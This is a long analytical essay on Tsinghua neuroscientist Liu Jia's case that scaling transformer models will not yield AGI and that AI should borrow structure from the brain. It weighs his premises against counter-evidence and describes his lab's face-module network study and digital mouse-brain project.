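# Liu Jia's case for brain-inspired intelligence as a route to AGI

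## Liu Jia's role at BAAI and how their view of AI changed

Liu Jia, a cognitive neuroscientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that enlarging today's AI models will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Liu thinks intelligence also needs the right structure, modeled on the biological brain, so psychology and neuroscience should guide the design of AI.

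These models are artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, weighting each signal by the strength of its connection, and passes on a result. The connection strengths make up most of the network's parameters. During training, the network works through examples in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the outputs closer to the right ones. A large model, like those behind chatbots, is a very large network of this kind that has learned from broad data, such as much of the text on the internet.

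Most large models share one network design, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates how much each token's meaning depends on the others in the passage. Scaling means improving a model by increasing its parameters, training data and computing power while keeping the design roughly the same. Part of the appeal is that researchers can do this without knowing how intelligence works.

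Brain-inspired intelligence (*leinao zhineng* in Chinese) is AI whose structure or learning rules come from findings about biological brains. According to KeAi's *Convergence of Brain-Inspired AI and AGI* (2023), a publisher's summary of a review article, the field combines neuroscience, psychology and computer science, and the human brain has more than 86 billion neurons, each able to form up to 10,000 connections. The border with ordinary AI is blurry because the artificial neural network began as a simplified picture of nerve cells. A neuroscientist and a logician devised the first artificial neuron, and a psychologist built the perceptron, an early network. In *大学要么凋亡，要么变革，清华顶流教授这样说* (2026), a profile by Zhou You in 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), Liu draws on this history to describe psychology as returning to AI, having been there at the start.

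### BAAI and Liu's post there

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit research institute. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, the city's science and technology commission and Haidian District launched it in November 2018 to support scientists working on the most basic problems in AI. Its founding members include leading AI companies, Chinese universities and research institutes. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, said BAAI should do what universities can't do and companies don't want to, according to a summary of an interview with him in Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025).

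BAAI builds large models, among other things. The South China Morning Post reported that people had downloaded its open-source language models more than 47 million times, at a point when Meta's Llama 3 was the leading American equivalent. BAAI also supports brain-inspired work, and Huang co-wrote a survey of that field, *Brain-inspired artificial intelligence research* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2024). Liu is therefore criticizing large models from inside an institute that has invested in both approaches.

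Liu holds the title of chief scientist at BAAI but does not run it. Huang chairs the institute, and the South China Morning Post named Wang Zhongyuan as its head. At a Chinese research institute, a chief scientist is ordinarily a senior researcher who sets the agenda for one line of work, often while holding a university chair, as Liu does at Tsinghua. Tsinghua's staff pages in Chinese (清华大学, *刘嘉*) and English (Tsinghua University, *Jia Liu*, 2021) both give Liu's BAAI title, but no research direction or starting date for the post. The Chinese page lists Liu's field as the cognitive and neural basis of AI, and in June 2020 Liu chaired a forum with nearly the same name, "Cognitive Neural Basis", at BAAI's yearly conference. The post probably covers that field, though the similar names are the only evidence for it.

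Liu's post at BAAI began sometime between 2020 and 2023. The programme for that forum, 北京智源大会 (2020), introduces Liu as a professor at Beijing Normal University and lists many honours but no post at BAAI. 牛 and 王 (Niu Fulian and Wang Qiang of the Tencent Research Institute) used the title when they interviewed Liu in late September 2023. Tsinghua's English page, which also gives the title, is dated August 2021, but it lists papers from 2023, so someone has edited it since and may have added the title then.

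### From faces to neural networks

Liu took a bachelor's and a master's degree in psychology at Peking University, with a minor in electronics and information systems. In 1997 they went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a doctorate under Nancy Kanwisher, who is best known for work on a small region of the human visual cortex that responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects. Liu's 2002 dissertation was on the cognitive and neural mechanisms of face recognition. Someone with this training might easily come to think that intelligence depends on particular structures as well as on the amount of brain available.

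Machines were then bad at recognising faces, and Zhou writes in China Newsweek that Liu felt AI would not surpass people. Deep neural networks, which have many layers of units, took off in 2012 and drew Liu's research towards AI. Liu's team trained a network to tell men's faces from women's, and Zhou reports that its accuracy could reach 100%. Liu was more surprised that the network showed psychological effects familiar from people. Zhou presents this as the moment when Liu realised that "a new silicon-based species" had been born (translated). The profile does not date the moment, and the phrase may partly reflect hindsight.

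The second BAAI Conference ran from 21 to 24 June 2020 and had 19 forums. Liu chaired the one on the afternoon of 22 June and was billed to give a talk there, "From Representation to Computation: the Cognitive NeuroIntelligence", which shows what their research looked like at the time. According to the abstract in the conference programme, the talk asked whether a network that performs as well as people does the task in a similar way. Liu's group compared people with two networks: VGGface, which had learned to identify individual faces, and AlexNet, which had learned to classify objects. To study how each decided between male and female, they used reverse correlation, which reconstructs the parts of an image that drive a decision. People and VGGface relied on similar information, mostly the coarse pattern of light and dark, but AlexNet did not.

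Liu's abstract drew the broad conclusion that "some degree of general visual intelligence can be realized independent of physical implementations". This is slightly at odds with what Liu argues now. The abstract suggests that the identification task might have made VGGface resemble people. If so, a fairly ordinary network became more human-like because of what it learned to do, without anyone copying the brain's structure. But comparing VGGface with AlexNet can't confirm this, because the two networks differ in design as well as training.

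The forum's organisers also proposed two ways for neuroscience to help AI research. Neuroscientists could use their methods (recording single cells, imaging, studying the effects of damage) to study the workings of artificial networks, which remain largely opaque. Findings about the brain could also suggest architectures, algorithms and built-in knowledge for the next generation of AI. Tsinghua University's English profile of Liu repeats this proposal almost word for word under a new name, AI of Brain and Cognition (ABC), Liu's term for a joint field in which each science is used to study and improve the other. Tsinghua University's *AI of Brain & Cognition Center* (2022) adds that hundreds of millions of years of evolution have tuned nervous systems to process information for survival in natural environments, so engineers have good reason to borrow from them.

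Liu recommended the brain as a source of designs for AI well before ChatGPT, and they still do. But their estimate of how far AI could get without drawing on the brain has changed a great deal.

### The second cognitive revolution

At the BAAI Conference in June 2022, according to China Newsweek, Liu said that humans were still the highest form of intelligence. Zhou's account appeared four years later and gives neither the title of the talk nor the forum, so it is weaker evidence than the 2020 abstract. By November, according to Zhou, Liu had come to think that joining the brain with AI was the new direction of human evolution. Zhou treats the release of ChatGPT as the turning point, but OpenAI released it on 30 November, which leaves about a day for it to have changed Liu's view that month. Either the change began earlier or the story was simplified in the retelling.

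Liu's views from the following year are much better documented, because the interview with Niu and Wang gives Liu's answers at length. Liu described ChatGPT as the start of a second cognitive revolution. The first, on Liu's account, took place 70,000 to 100,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* went from refining the same few stone tools to making ornaments, carvings and many new kinds of object. Liu attributed this change to a new habit of thinking in rules of the form "if this and that are true, then something else follows". For example, a person who sees that a cord goes through a hole in a bead can work out that a pole would go through a hole in a cloth, which is a first step towards making a sail.

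The second revolution would be larger still, because it would create a new intelligent species alongside people. Liu used "AGI" here to mean something closer to a new form of life, perhaps with its own consciousness, and not only a system with a full range of human abilities. They thought consciousness was bound to appear once a model was large enough. They granted that ChatGPT was not yet AGI, but they saw it as the spark and the remaining work as "only an engineering problem" (translated).

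The 2023 interview is about as favourable to scaling as anything Liu has said. They suggested that the essence of intelligence may come down to a single word, "big" (translated). They argued that people are cleverer than monkeys, and monkeys cleverer than mice, because their brains are big enough, and that certain abilities appear in a large model that a small one lacks. But Liu added that size is necessary, not sufficient. Coaches pick tall basketball players, although tall people don't always play well, and elephants and whales have larger brains than humans do. A large model is also useless without enough good text to learn from, just as a large brain needs education.

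That qualification is the main link between Liu's views in 2023 and 2026. If size is not sufficient, something else has to make up the difference, and in 2023 Liu's candidates were knowledge and data. Liu hardly mentioned structure, even though the prehistoric example suggests that it matters. Neanderthals, whom Liu cited as the losers of the first revolution, had brains about as large as those of *Homo sapiens*, so brain size is unlikely to have given our ancestors their advantage.

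Liu listed four advantages of AI over people: unlimited computing power, unlimited storage, unlimited lifespan, and the ability to learn things too complex for a human mind. In the same period, China Newsweek reports, Liu called it close to certain that AI would surpass people in every area. Within about a year, they had gone from placing humans at the top to doubting that humans could compete.

### Away from the transformer

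The next change matters most for Liu's present argument and is the least well documented. In recent years, Zhou writes in China Newsweek, Liu wrestled with the number of parameters in artificial networks and thought of taking the large-model route based on the transformer, but found it "wildly wrong" (translated). The quoted words are apparently Liu's and the rest is Zhou's. In the original Chinese, Zhou writes only that Liu considered this route, not that they built a large model and saw it fail, and gives no experiment or date. The remark is therefore evidence of what Liu believes, and the case against the transformer has to rest on Liu's reasons.

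Liu's research changed direction when they gave up magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which they had used since their doctorate, partly because artificial networks offered a finer-grained way to study the brain. They then approached intelligence as a product of evolution and turned to studying people, monkeys and finally mice. On 27 March 2025 Liu, by then chair of Tsinghua University's psychology department, gave a lecture there. Its title, given in the university's notice *What can psychology and brain science do for AI?* (2025), sums up the new emphasis. The next month the department finished a laboratory for imaging the neurons of living mice, and Liu's group is using such recordings to build a digital mouse brain.

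BAAI has moved somewhat in the same direction. The eighth BAAI Conference, in June 2026, held the first all-day forum on AI and neuroscience and made brain-inspired intelligence a separate topic, according to the news site Huanqiu (环球网) in *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026). Huang closed the forum by arguing that AI will in the long run need neural structures more powerful and efficient than the transformer. Liu judges the transformer much more harshly than Huang, who did not call it a mistake and presented BAAI's large models and its simulations of living things as two halves of one programme.

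It is unclear whether Liu spoke at that forum, since Huanqiu lists Tsinghua among the speakers' institutions but doesn't name Liu. It is also unclear whether Liu joined a livestream on AI and brain science that BAAI's scholars held on 25 August. *人工智能x脑科学，能否打开智能新边界？* (2026), a notice in 北京日报 (Beijing Daily), advertised the livestream as featuring experts from Tsinghua and elsewhere. Liu's appearances are documented at only two BAAI Conferences, in 2020 and 2022, and only the 2020 appearance has a title and an abstract.

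When Zhou visited in July 2026, Liu wrote 32 × 56 × 83 on a sheet of paper and asked how fast anyone could work it out in their head. Liu said a calculator would already have finished, then asked whether a calculator, or even a great many calculators, would have intelligence. According to Zhou, Liu thinks current AI is still at the level of solving olympiad problems and is not essentially different from many calculators. Zhou also writes in China Newsweek that Liu has "always" believed AGI lies in the human brain and not in large models. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 interview, or with Zhou's remark later in the same profile that Liu's view of AI has gone back and forth.

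Despite the calculator comparison, Liu takes seriously what large models can do. They told Zhou about FARS, an automated research system that wrote nearly 200 papers in a little over 400 hours, more than a tenth of them good enough for a conference, and warned against believing that only humans can do research. Liu said scientists who refuse to use AI will fall behind like a horse-drawn carriage behind a train.

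## Why Liu thinks scaling is not enough

Liu makes the case against scaling in pieces, across an interview, a lecture summary and a magazine profile in which much of the wording is the journalist's. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. Size is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient.
2. The abilities that took evolution longest, such as acting in the world, are harder than language and mathematics.
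3. Larger models will run into limits of capability and energy.
4. Intelligence needs particular structures, and the biological brain is the model for them.
5. AI's main ideas came from psychology and neuroscience, and future ones will too.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, because someone could accept premises 1 to 3 and still think that large models need only better data or an architecture with no counterpart in any animal.

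### Premise 1: size is necessary but not sufficient

In 2023, Liu still suspected that size might be the essence of intelligence and gave Niu and Wang an evolutionary argument for it. The human brain tripled in volume in about three million years. Liu argued that once our ancestors walked upright, even a slightly larger brain gave them a large advantage, mainly by making them better at imitation. If one member of a tribe works out how to make fire, the others gain only if they can copy the method. According to Liu, good imitators also found mates more easily.

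Liu then qualified this with a thought experiment. In it, a newborn sent back 5,000 years would grow up no cleverer than the locals, because their brains have the same structure, while an adult sent back would become their spiritual leader because of what the adult already knows. But scaling already means adding data along with parameters, so the need for knowledge as well as size is not an objection to it. Premise 1 counts against scaling only if scaling leaves out the missing ingredient.

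According to China Newsweek, Liu attributed the burst of invention 70,000 to 100,000 years ago to brain volume passing a critical value. But in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) found from fossils that *Homo sapiens* already had brain sizes within today's range 300,000 years ago, and that brain shape reached its modern form only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The growth in brain size came too early to explain the burst. A change in the brain's organisation fits the dates better and is also closer to what Liu argues now.

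Liu also cited emergence, the sudden appearance of new abilities in models above a certain size, as evidence for a threshold. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a Georgetown University review, cites research that traced some of these jumps to the way the tests were scored. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, steady improvement can look like a leap. Larger models still do better, but the parallel with a critical brain volume is weaker than Liu suggested.

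### Premise 2: old abilities are harder than new ones

Zhou notes in the China Newsweek profile that modern speech is at most 500,000 years old and writing about 6,000, while the evolution from single cells to humans took nearly 3.8 billion years. If harder abilities take longer to evolve, language and mathematics are relatively easy. Roboticists know a version of this idea as Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers reason like adults than perceive and move like toddlers. Liu infers that AI's next breakthrough will be in dealing with the real world.

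However, an ability's evolutionary age is a poor measure of how hard it is to engineer. Vision is hundreds of millions of years old, yet recognising faces was one of the first things deep networks did well, as Liu's own group found. There was also little selection pressure for mathematical ability, which may be why it appeared so late.

The premise therefore depends on what machines can and can't do. If Liu meant the July comparison with olympiad problems and calculators as a ceiling on AI, it was already wrong. The Decoder (May 2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in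 three or more dimensions. A great many calculators would add only brute force, and Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that brute force was highly unlikely to find this counterexample.

Liu may have meant the narrower claim that skill at problems with fixed rules and checkable answers, which include hard proofs as well as olympiad problems, may be little guide to how well a system can act in the world. The proofs aren't evidence against that claim, and robots' performance so far mostly supports it. Zheng Cuiying (郑, 2026), in *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期*, reported from the June BAAI Conference that Wang Zhongyuan, who heads BAAI, still found robots weak at handling varied settings, carrying skills over to new situations and doing several tasks. Wang expected large-scale use in homes to take a long time, though partly for reasons unrelated to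 intelligence, such as battery life.

Driverless cars are harder to reconcile with Liu's argument. Fortune (November 2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, reported the company's finding that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles. That same month California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure, the sort of unplanned situation where Liu would expect trouble. The blog kingjinsight summarises an undated podcast with a "Professor Liu Jia", very probably the same person, who treats driving as a closed problem and dodging sudden danger as an open one. The distinction has some merit, but if Liu reclassifies each success as a closed problem, nothing could count against his premise.

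The podcast summary adds an argument from anatomy. About 70 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, such as by adjusting a person's grip for a full or an empty cup. The summary says the cerebellum has six or seven times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, but the usual count of 16 billion cortical neurons makes the ratio a little over four. Neuron counts are also an unreliable guide to importance, since a few people born without a cerebellum have learned to walk and talk, though late and clumsily.

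If robots do lag for a deep reason, it may be a shortage of data. In an interview in the same issue of China Securities Journal, Wang said that a person sees at once what will happen to a cup falling off a table, while AI can't yet manage the whole chain from perceiving it to acting. Wang put much of the blame on the scarcity of recordings of physical interaction, and hoped that robots in use would build up an "internet of the physical world" (translated). People can test this explanation against Liu's. If Wang is right, robots will improve steadily as recordings accumulate, even with networks like today's, whereas Liu's diagnosis implies that the gains will be disappointing.

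The linguist Yuan Yulin (袁, 2025) argues in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* that text already supplies more of this knowledge than one might think. Yuan analyses sentences with "table" and "hungry" and finds that they contain a good deal of information about how people use objects and what sensations lead them to do. A model trained on enough such sentences can build an approximate picture of the world, so Yuan thinks language models can still lead to AGI. However, knowing what people do with tables is still some way from being able to physically handle one.

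### Premise 3: limits of capability and energy

Zhou writes in the profile that models fed more data will hit bottlenecks in both capability and energy. The claim follows a quotation from Liu but may be Zhou's own.

Predictions of a ceiling on AI capability have a poor record. Hannas and colleagues quote critics including Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, who said that large models lack causal and mathematical reasoning, and Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, who called their logical reasoning weak. The models' mathematical work in 2026 has made both judgements outdated, at least in mathematics. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman, thinks that only language data has run short. In Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, a 2026 interview in English, he argues that scaling can continue on scientific measurements, down to data about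 molecules.

The largest AI data centers are built to use far more power than a human brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) that Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in operation, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment, about 47 million times the brain's power.

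That ratio compares one person with a facility that can train models and serve a great many users. If 47 million people used Colossus 2 at once, each would account for about 20 watts. Learning is harder to compare, because every person has to learn afresh, whereas a company can train a model once and copy it. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, assuming a constant 20 watts, and Colossus 2 could use that much in 13 seconds. A training run that took up the whole site for 90 days would use as much energy as about 580,000 brains use in 20 years. That would be far too much for teaching one person, but it is modest for a model with a hundred million users.

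The brain does prove that much more efficient intelligence is physically possible. Its efficiency might come from how neurons connect, which would support premise 4, or from what they are made of, which would call for new chips rather than a new network design. The Tsinghua institute partly blames current models' inefficiency on dense activation, in which the whole network works on every token, and recommends networks that use only some of their parts at a time. Many large models already do this with a design called mixture of experts, and they are still transformers.

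For now, energy limits budgets more than it limits intelligence. Zheng reports that companies raised token prices in 2026 and that enthusiasm for OpenClaw, a tool for running AI agents, cooled partly because of the cost. Wang expects prices to fall.

### Premise 4: the brain as the model

Few people deny that intelligence needs structure, and a transformer is itself a structure. The claim that the structure should be the brain's is separate, and scientists in China disagree about it. Hannas and colleagues quote Zeng Yi, who leads a brain-inspired AI laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as believing that "only by mirroring" the brain and its evolution can people build truly meaningful and beneficial AI. Tang Jie, who designed several Chinese large models, thinks AGI need not work as the brain does, though studying the brain may help people build it. Tang's view is much easier to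 defend, and it provides most of the justification Liu needs for the research.

To support the stronger version, Liu has to identify the missing structures. The podcast summary on kingjinsight lists three.

- **Complex neurons.** Unlike an artificial unit, a biological neuron changes over time and, in the summary's words, has computing power "equivalent to 5–8 layers of a deep neural network". The figure probably comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), who needed a network that deep to reproduce the behaviour of one simulated cortical neuron. Their result cuts both ways, since it also means that enough simple units can do the same job.
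- **Long-range feedback.** Roughly 40% of the brain's connections carry signals back over long distances, for example from the frontal lobe to the visual cortex, whereas signals in a transformer go only forwards. This is true of a single pass through the network. But a model writing an answer takes in each token it has produced before it chooses the next, so it can revise its own reasoning.
- **Parallel processing.** Transformers supposedly handle everything one token at a time. As stated, this is wrong. They produce text in sequence but process the whole input in parallel, which is a main reason engineers adopted them.

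The case for complex neurons gained some support in October 2026 from a study in *Science* by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which CCTV reported in *我国科学家破解大脑灵活决策之谜* (央视网, 2026). The researchers trained mice to work out a hidden rule from sounds, then changed the rule without warning while watching neurons in the auditory cortex through a microscope. The far branches of a neuron carried the rule the mouse had inferred, the cell body received the sounds, and the cell compared the two. Connections between neurons strengthened only after the rule had proved reliable. CCTV suggests that AI with such neurons could infer new rules from a few examples, and says today's systems need at least 10,000 times as much training as people for language and image recognition.

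The brain's ability to learn from so little is probably the best reason to look to it. Still, large models can already pick up a new rule from a few examples in a prompt without changing any connection strengths. They need vast training to do this, and the mouse study doesn't show that more complex neurons would reduce the amount needed.

Huang accepts that structure matters but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In the Geopolitechs interview, he compares the transformer to DNA. It supplies the basic structure, which training on data then shapes, as an environment shapes an animal. Huang thinks the training task, predicting the next token, captures the core of intelligence, because every intelligent system uses the past to infer the future, including an animal deciding whether to flee. To predict well in a long novel, a model has to relate characters and events across dozens of chapters,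 so a simple task forces it to learn a complicated structure.

Huang's evidence is Emu3, a BAAI model that predicts text, images and video as tokens. It performed about as well as leading specialised models. An adapted version also produced robot actions and matched purpose-built models on CALVIN, a test of long sequences of manipulation. This result is also relevant to premise 2, although CALVIN is a simulation and homes are much messier.

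Huang and Liu partly disagree about what "AGI" means. Huang says AGI already exists to some extent if it means the ability to do a wide variety of tasks, and remains an open question if it requires self-awareness. In 2023, Liu used the term for something like a new species. Huang is also less committed to the transformer than the interview suggests. Hannas and colleagues cite his earlier view that AGI depends on combining large models with brain-inspired AI and embodiment, and at a conference in June 2026 he called for stronger structures. According to Huanqiu, he also repeated a forecast there that AI would surpass people physically in about 2035.

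A more general objection comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton reviewed the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their knowledge of the problem into their systems. This helped at first but later held them back, and methods that made better use of growing computing power overtook theirs. Sutton advised researchers to rely on search and learning, which keep improving with more computation, and to stop building in our ideas of how minds work.

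Liu's laboratory at Tsinghua University wants to do some of what Sutton warned against, by building in architectures, algorithms and knowledge from neuroscience. Sutton's objection applies most strongly to the knowledge. It applies less to a learning rule taken from the brain, which could be as general as any other and improve with computation in the same way. Sutton's essay doesn't vindicate large language models either. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called them a dead end because they imitate people and don't learn from their own experience. Liu has a similar complaint, that they have no drive to keep growing.

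### Premise 5: AI's debt to psychology and neuroscience

Most of Liu's historical examples are accurate. The neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts devised the first artificial neuron in 1943, and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron. Zhou dates the perceptron to 1956, but Ji Rongrong's 2026 lecture slides give 1957, the usual date. Sutton and Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, both took first degrees in psychology, as noted in the announcement of Liu's 2025 lecture at Tsinghua University. The announcement also credits Sutton with basing algorithms on behaviourist theory, which is fair, though reinforcement learning also owes a great deal to the mathematics of control.

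Backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, is a worse example. It works backwards from an error to find how much each connection contributed. China Newsweek credits it to psychologists and cognitive scientists, and the psychologist David Rumelhart helped make it famous in 1986, but the mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa had published the core calculation in 1970. The brain probably doesn't learn this way. Xu Bo and Pu Muming of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom Hannas and colleagues also cite, suggest improving backpropagation or replacing it with something more biologically plausible. Still, today's large models are trained with it, so AI has done very well with a method that departs from the brain.

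The lecture notice also describes transformers as "deeply inspired by brain and cognitive mechanisms", which is hard to reconcile with Liu's case for brain-inspired design. If the transformer is a success for that approach, then brain-inspired designs can still have the faults Liu finds in it. It seems more likely that the resemblance is superficial, in which case the most successful design in AI is based very little on the brain.

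Liu's use of flight raises a similar difficulty. Liu recalls in the China Newsweek profile that when Hinton began working on neural networks, people scoffed that flying requires understanding aerodynamics, not copying feathers or flapping wings. Hinton and others then proved, in Zhou's words, that imitation was "the only correct direction" (translated). Yet Liu also believes in a general theory of intelligence that would cover brains and machines, as aerodynamics covers birds and aeroplanes. With such a theory, engineers could build intelligent machines without copying the brain, as the scoffers argued.

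The two uses are consistent if imitation comes first and theory later. But then the brain is a guide for people who don't have the theory yet, and it need not be the only guide. Huang uses flight to argue that engineers can build AI before anyone understands it, since the Wright brothers flew before aerodynamics was mature.

The Wrights' method doesn't fully support either argument. They copied the way birds twist their wings to keep their balance, but they used propellers instead of flapping. They also tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel they built. Hinton was similarly selective, keeping adjustable connections between simple units and leaving out most of what neuroscientists know about real neurons. Without a theory of intelligence, Liu can't tell in advance whether complex neurons and long-range feedback are worth copying, like the twist of the wing, or unnecessary, like feathers. The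 way to find out is to build networks that have them and compare their results with those of ordinary networks.

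## The research meant to turn brain science into better AI

Liu's programme for building and comparing such networks, AI of Brain and Cognition (ABC), both studies artificial networks with the methods of brain science and uses findings about brains to design new ones. Tsinghua University's profile of Liu presents both as ways to improve AI. The ABC centre at Tsinghua also aims, according to its page, to use AI to help brain science. Researchers cannot repeat the brain's evolution, but they can "re-run" it in artificial networks by varying the networks' design and surroundings. A study of this kind can help brain science without improving AI.

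Most of the programme's published work seems to belong to the first direction. Liu's profile lists seven AI papers, dated 2020 to 2023. Judging by their titles, all seven examine existing models rather than propose new designs, but the list is a selection and includes nothing from the past three years.

### A network trained without faces

The best example is a study of the question Liu worked on as a student, whether the brain's face region is built in or forms because people see so many faces. Scientists can't raise children without exposing them to faces, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained a network without faces instead. They used AlexNet, the object classifier from Liu's 2020 talk. Liu was the last of the paper's four authors.

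AlexNet normally learns from about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The team ran face-detection software over them, and then two people separately checked the images. If either saw a human or other primate face, even in a cartoon or on an artefact, the team removed the image. They also dropped every category left with fewer than 640 images. This cut the training set by almost half, to 662,619 images in 736 categories.

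The team looked for a face module in AlexNet's fifth layer, which has 256 channels. A channel is a group of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. The team showed the network faces and 204 kinds of object and measured each channel's average response to each category. They counted a channel as face-selective if its response was highest for faces and differed significantly, in the statistical sense, from its response to the next-highest category.

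The network trained without faces had two face-selective channels and the ordinary AlexNet had four. The two channels were much less selective, responding on average 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the next category, compared with 3.63 times in the ordinary network. Xu and colleagues trained five more networks without faces, and each developed one or two face-selective channels.

They also measured how well the networks handled faces, and repeated the test with a deeper network, ResNet-18:

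| Network | Recognising that an image shows a face | Telling 133 people apart |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, no faces in training | 86.5% | 69.3% |
| Ordinary AlexNet | 93.9% | 65.9% |
| ResNet-18, no faces in training | 92.9% | 65.3% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 59.8% |

These scores show that the features a network learns from objects are good enough to build face recognition on, but not that a network can identify people without ever seeing a face. To get the scores, the team replaced the final layers and trained the new ones on faces, including 250 photographs of each of the 133 people.

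The network trained without faces also processed them more like objects. Upright faces produce a stronger response than upside-down ones in people and in the ordinary AlexNet, but the face channels in the network trained without faces showed no significant difference. Its responses to faces were closer to its responses to bowling pins than they were in the ordinary AlexNet. Xu and colleagues concluded that a face module can develop from general visual experience, with no built-in template, and that seeing faces then sharpens it.

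The first half of that conclusion is less secure than it looks. The team removed primate faces but not those of dogs and cats, and AlexNet's training set contains a great many dogs. A later study, *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024), eases this worry, because object-trained networks still handled faces in human-like ways when the researchers left animal images out of the initial training. (These networks did show an inversion effect, but after retraining of the final layer on faces.)

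The harder problem is that face-selective units may not need any experience. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random connection strengths and didn't train it. They found that about 250 of the 43,264 units in each network's fifth layer were face-selective, with selectivity comparable to that of neurons in monkeys. They also found units selective for other objects. Their numbers can't be compared with those of Xu's team, because they counted single units and Xu's team counted whole channels. But some of the selectivity that Xu's team credits to seeing objects could have been there before training.

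Arcaro and colleagues got yet another result with macaques. They raised the monkeys for a year with masked carers and kept other monkeys out of their sight. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, brain scans then showed regions for hands, bodies and scenes but none for faces, and later exposure to faces never fully made up for the lack. This may be less of a contradiction than it seems, since Xu and colleagues note that the same monkeys had weak, variable responses to faces where the region would normally be, and a channel that prefers faces by a factor of 1.29 is also a weak face module.

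The study is good evidence that the methods of brain science can reveal something about artificial networks, but it complicates Liu's larger argument. Liu now says that intelligence needs structure modelled on the brain, yet a somewhat brain-like structure appeared in a network that nobody had designed to have it. AlexNet's layered design does come partly from research on the visual cortex, so the result suggests that a rough outline borrowed from the brain may be enough, with training filling in the detail. Copying a real brain neuron by neuron would then be much less important.

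### The mouse digital brain

Copying a real brain is nevertheless what Liu's laboratory is now attempting. The profile in China Newsweek describes the work on the digital mouse brain roughly as follows:

1. An experimenter removes a piece of a mouse's skull and puts a glass window in its place.
2. The window lasts three to six months. During this time the group can repeatedly image the neurons beneath it, which appear as flashing green dots among dark blood vessels.
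3. Between sessions the mouse lives freely in a transparent box, so that it produces varied data.
4. The group uses the data as the biological basis for a simulated network of a new kind.

The group uses calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent marker shows the calcium that flows into a neuron when it fires. The profile gives little detail about the last step, but presumably the group would adjust the simulated network until its activity matched the recordings. According to a caption, the platform can hold a mouse fixed to the bench during imaging. If that is the usual procedure, the group records free behaviour and neural activity at different times and has no direct record of what the neurons do while the mouse explores.

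Liu presents the mouse as the next step in a progression toward larger brains. A roundworm has 302 neurons, a fruit fly about 150,000 and, by the profile's count, a mouse about 74 million. Each increase is nearly 500-fold. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 1,160 times as many as a mouse's.

Liu thinks current computers can handle 74 million neurons, which is plausible. If each neuron in a mouse brain has 1,000 to 10,000 connections, the brain has 74 billion to 740 billion connections, which is within the range of parameter counts in large models. Finding the right values for those connections is harder, because Liu's group has to get its data through a small window in a skull, while a company can train a large model on as much text as it can collect.

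The microscopes that laboratories usually use for calcium imaging reach less than a millimetre or so into the brain, which is several millimetres deep, so they miss structures such as the brainstem unless the experimenter removes tissue or inserts a lens. Calcium signals also fade over a large fraction of a second, while a nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second. Most importantly, imaging shows which neurons are active but not how they are connected. Many different networks can produce the same activity but might behave quite differently in situations the recordings don't cover.

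In 2025 another group, the MICrONS consortium, published recordings from about 75,000 neurons in one mouse's visual cortex, along with a wiring map of some 500 million connections in the same cubic millimetre. This took a large team years of work, and 75,000 neurons is about 0.1% of the total Liu wants to simulate. A digital mouse would also need some version of a body, which supplies most of a brain's input and carries out its decisions.

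The profile overstates the case when it says scientists have already simulated the worm very completely. Biologists have had a nearly complete map of its wiring since 1986, but the map doesn't show how strong each connection is, or even whether it excites or inhibits. Randi and colleagues tested the map in 2023 by stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time and watching the others respond. The signals often spread differently than expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance.

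One of the best worm simulations comes from BAAI itself. Zhao, Wang and colleagues published it in 2024. Their simulated worm has a body and muscles, swims in a simulated fluid, and wriggles towards food much as a real one does. But its working circuit has 136 of a real worm's 302 neurons, and the team had detailed electrical recordings from only a handful of cell types to base them on. The simulation doesn't include learning, mating or egg-laying.

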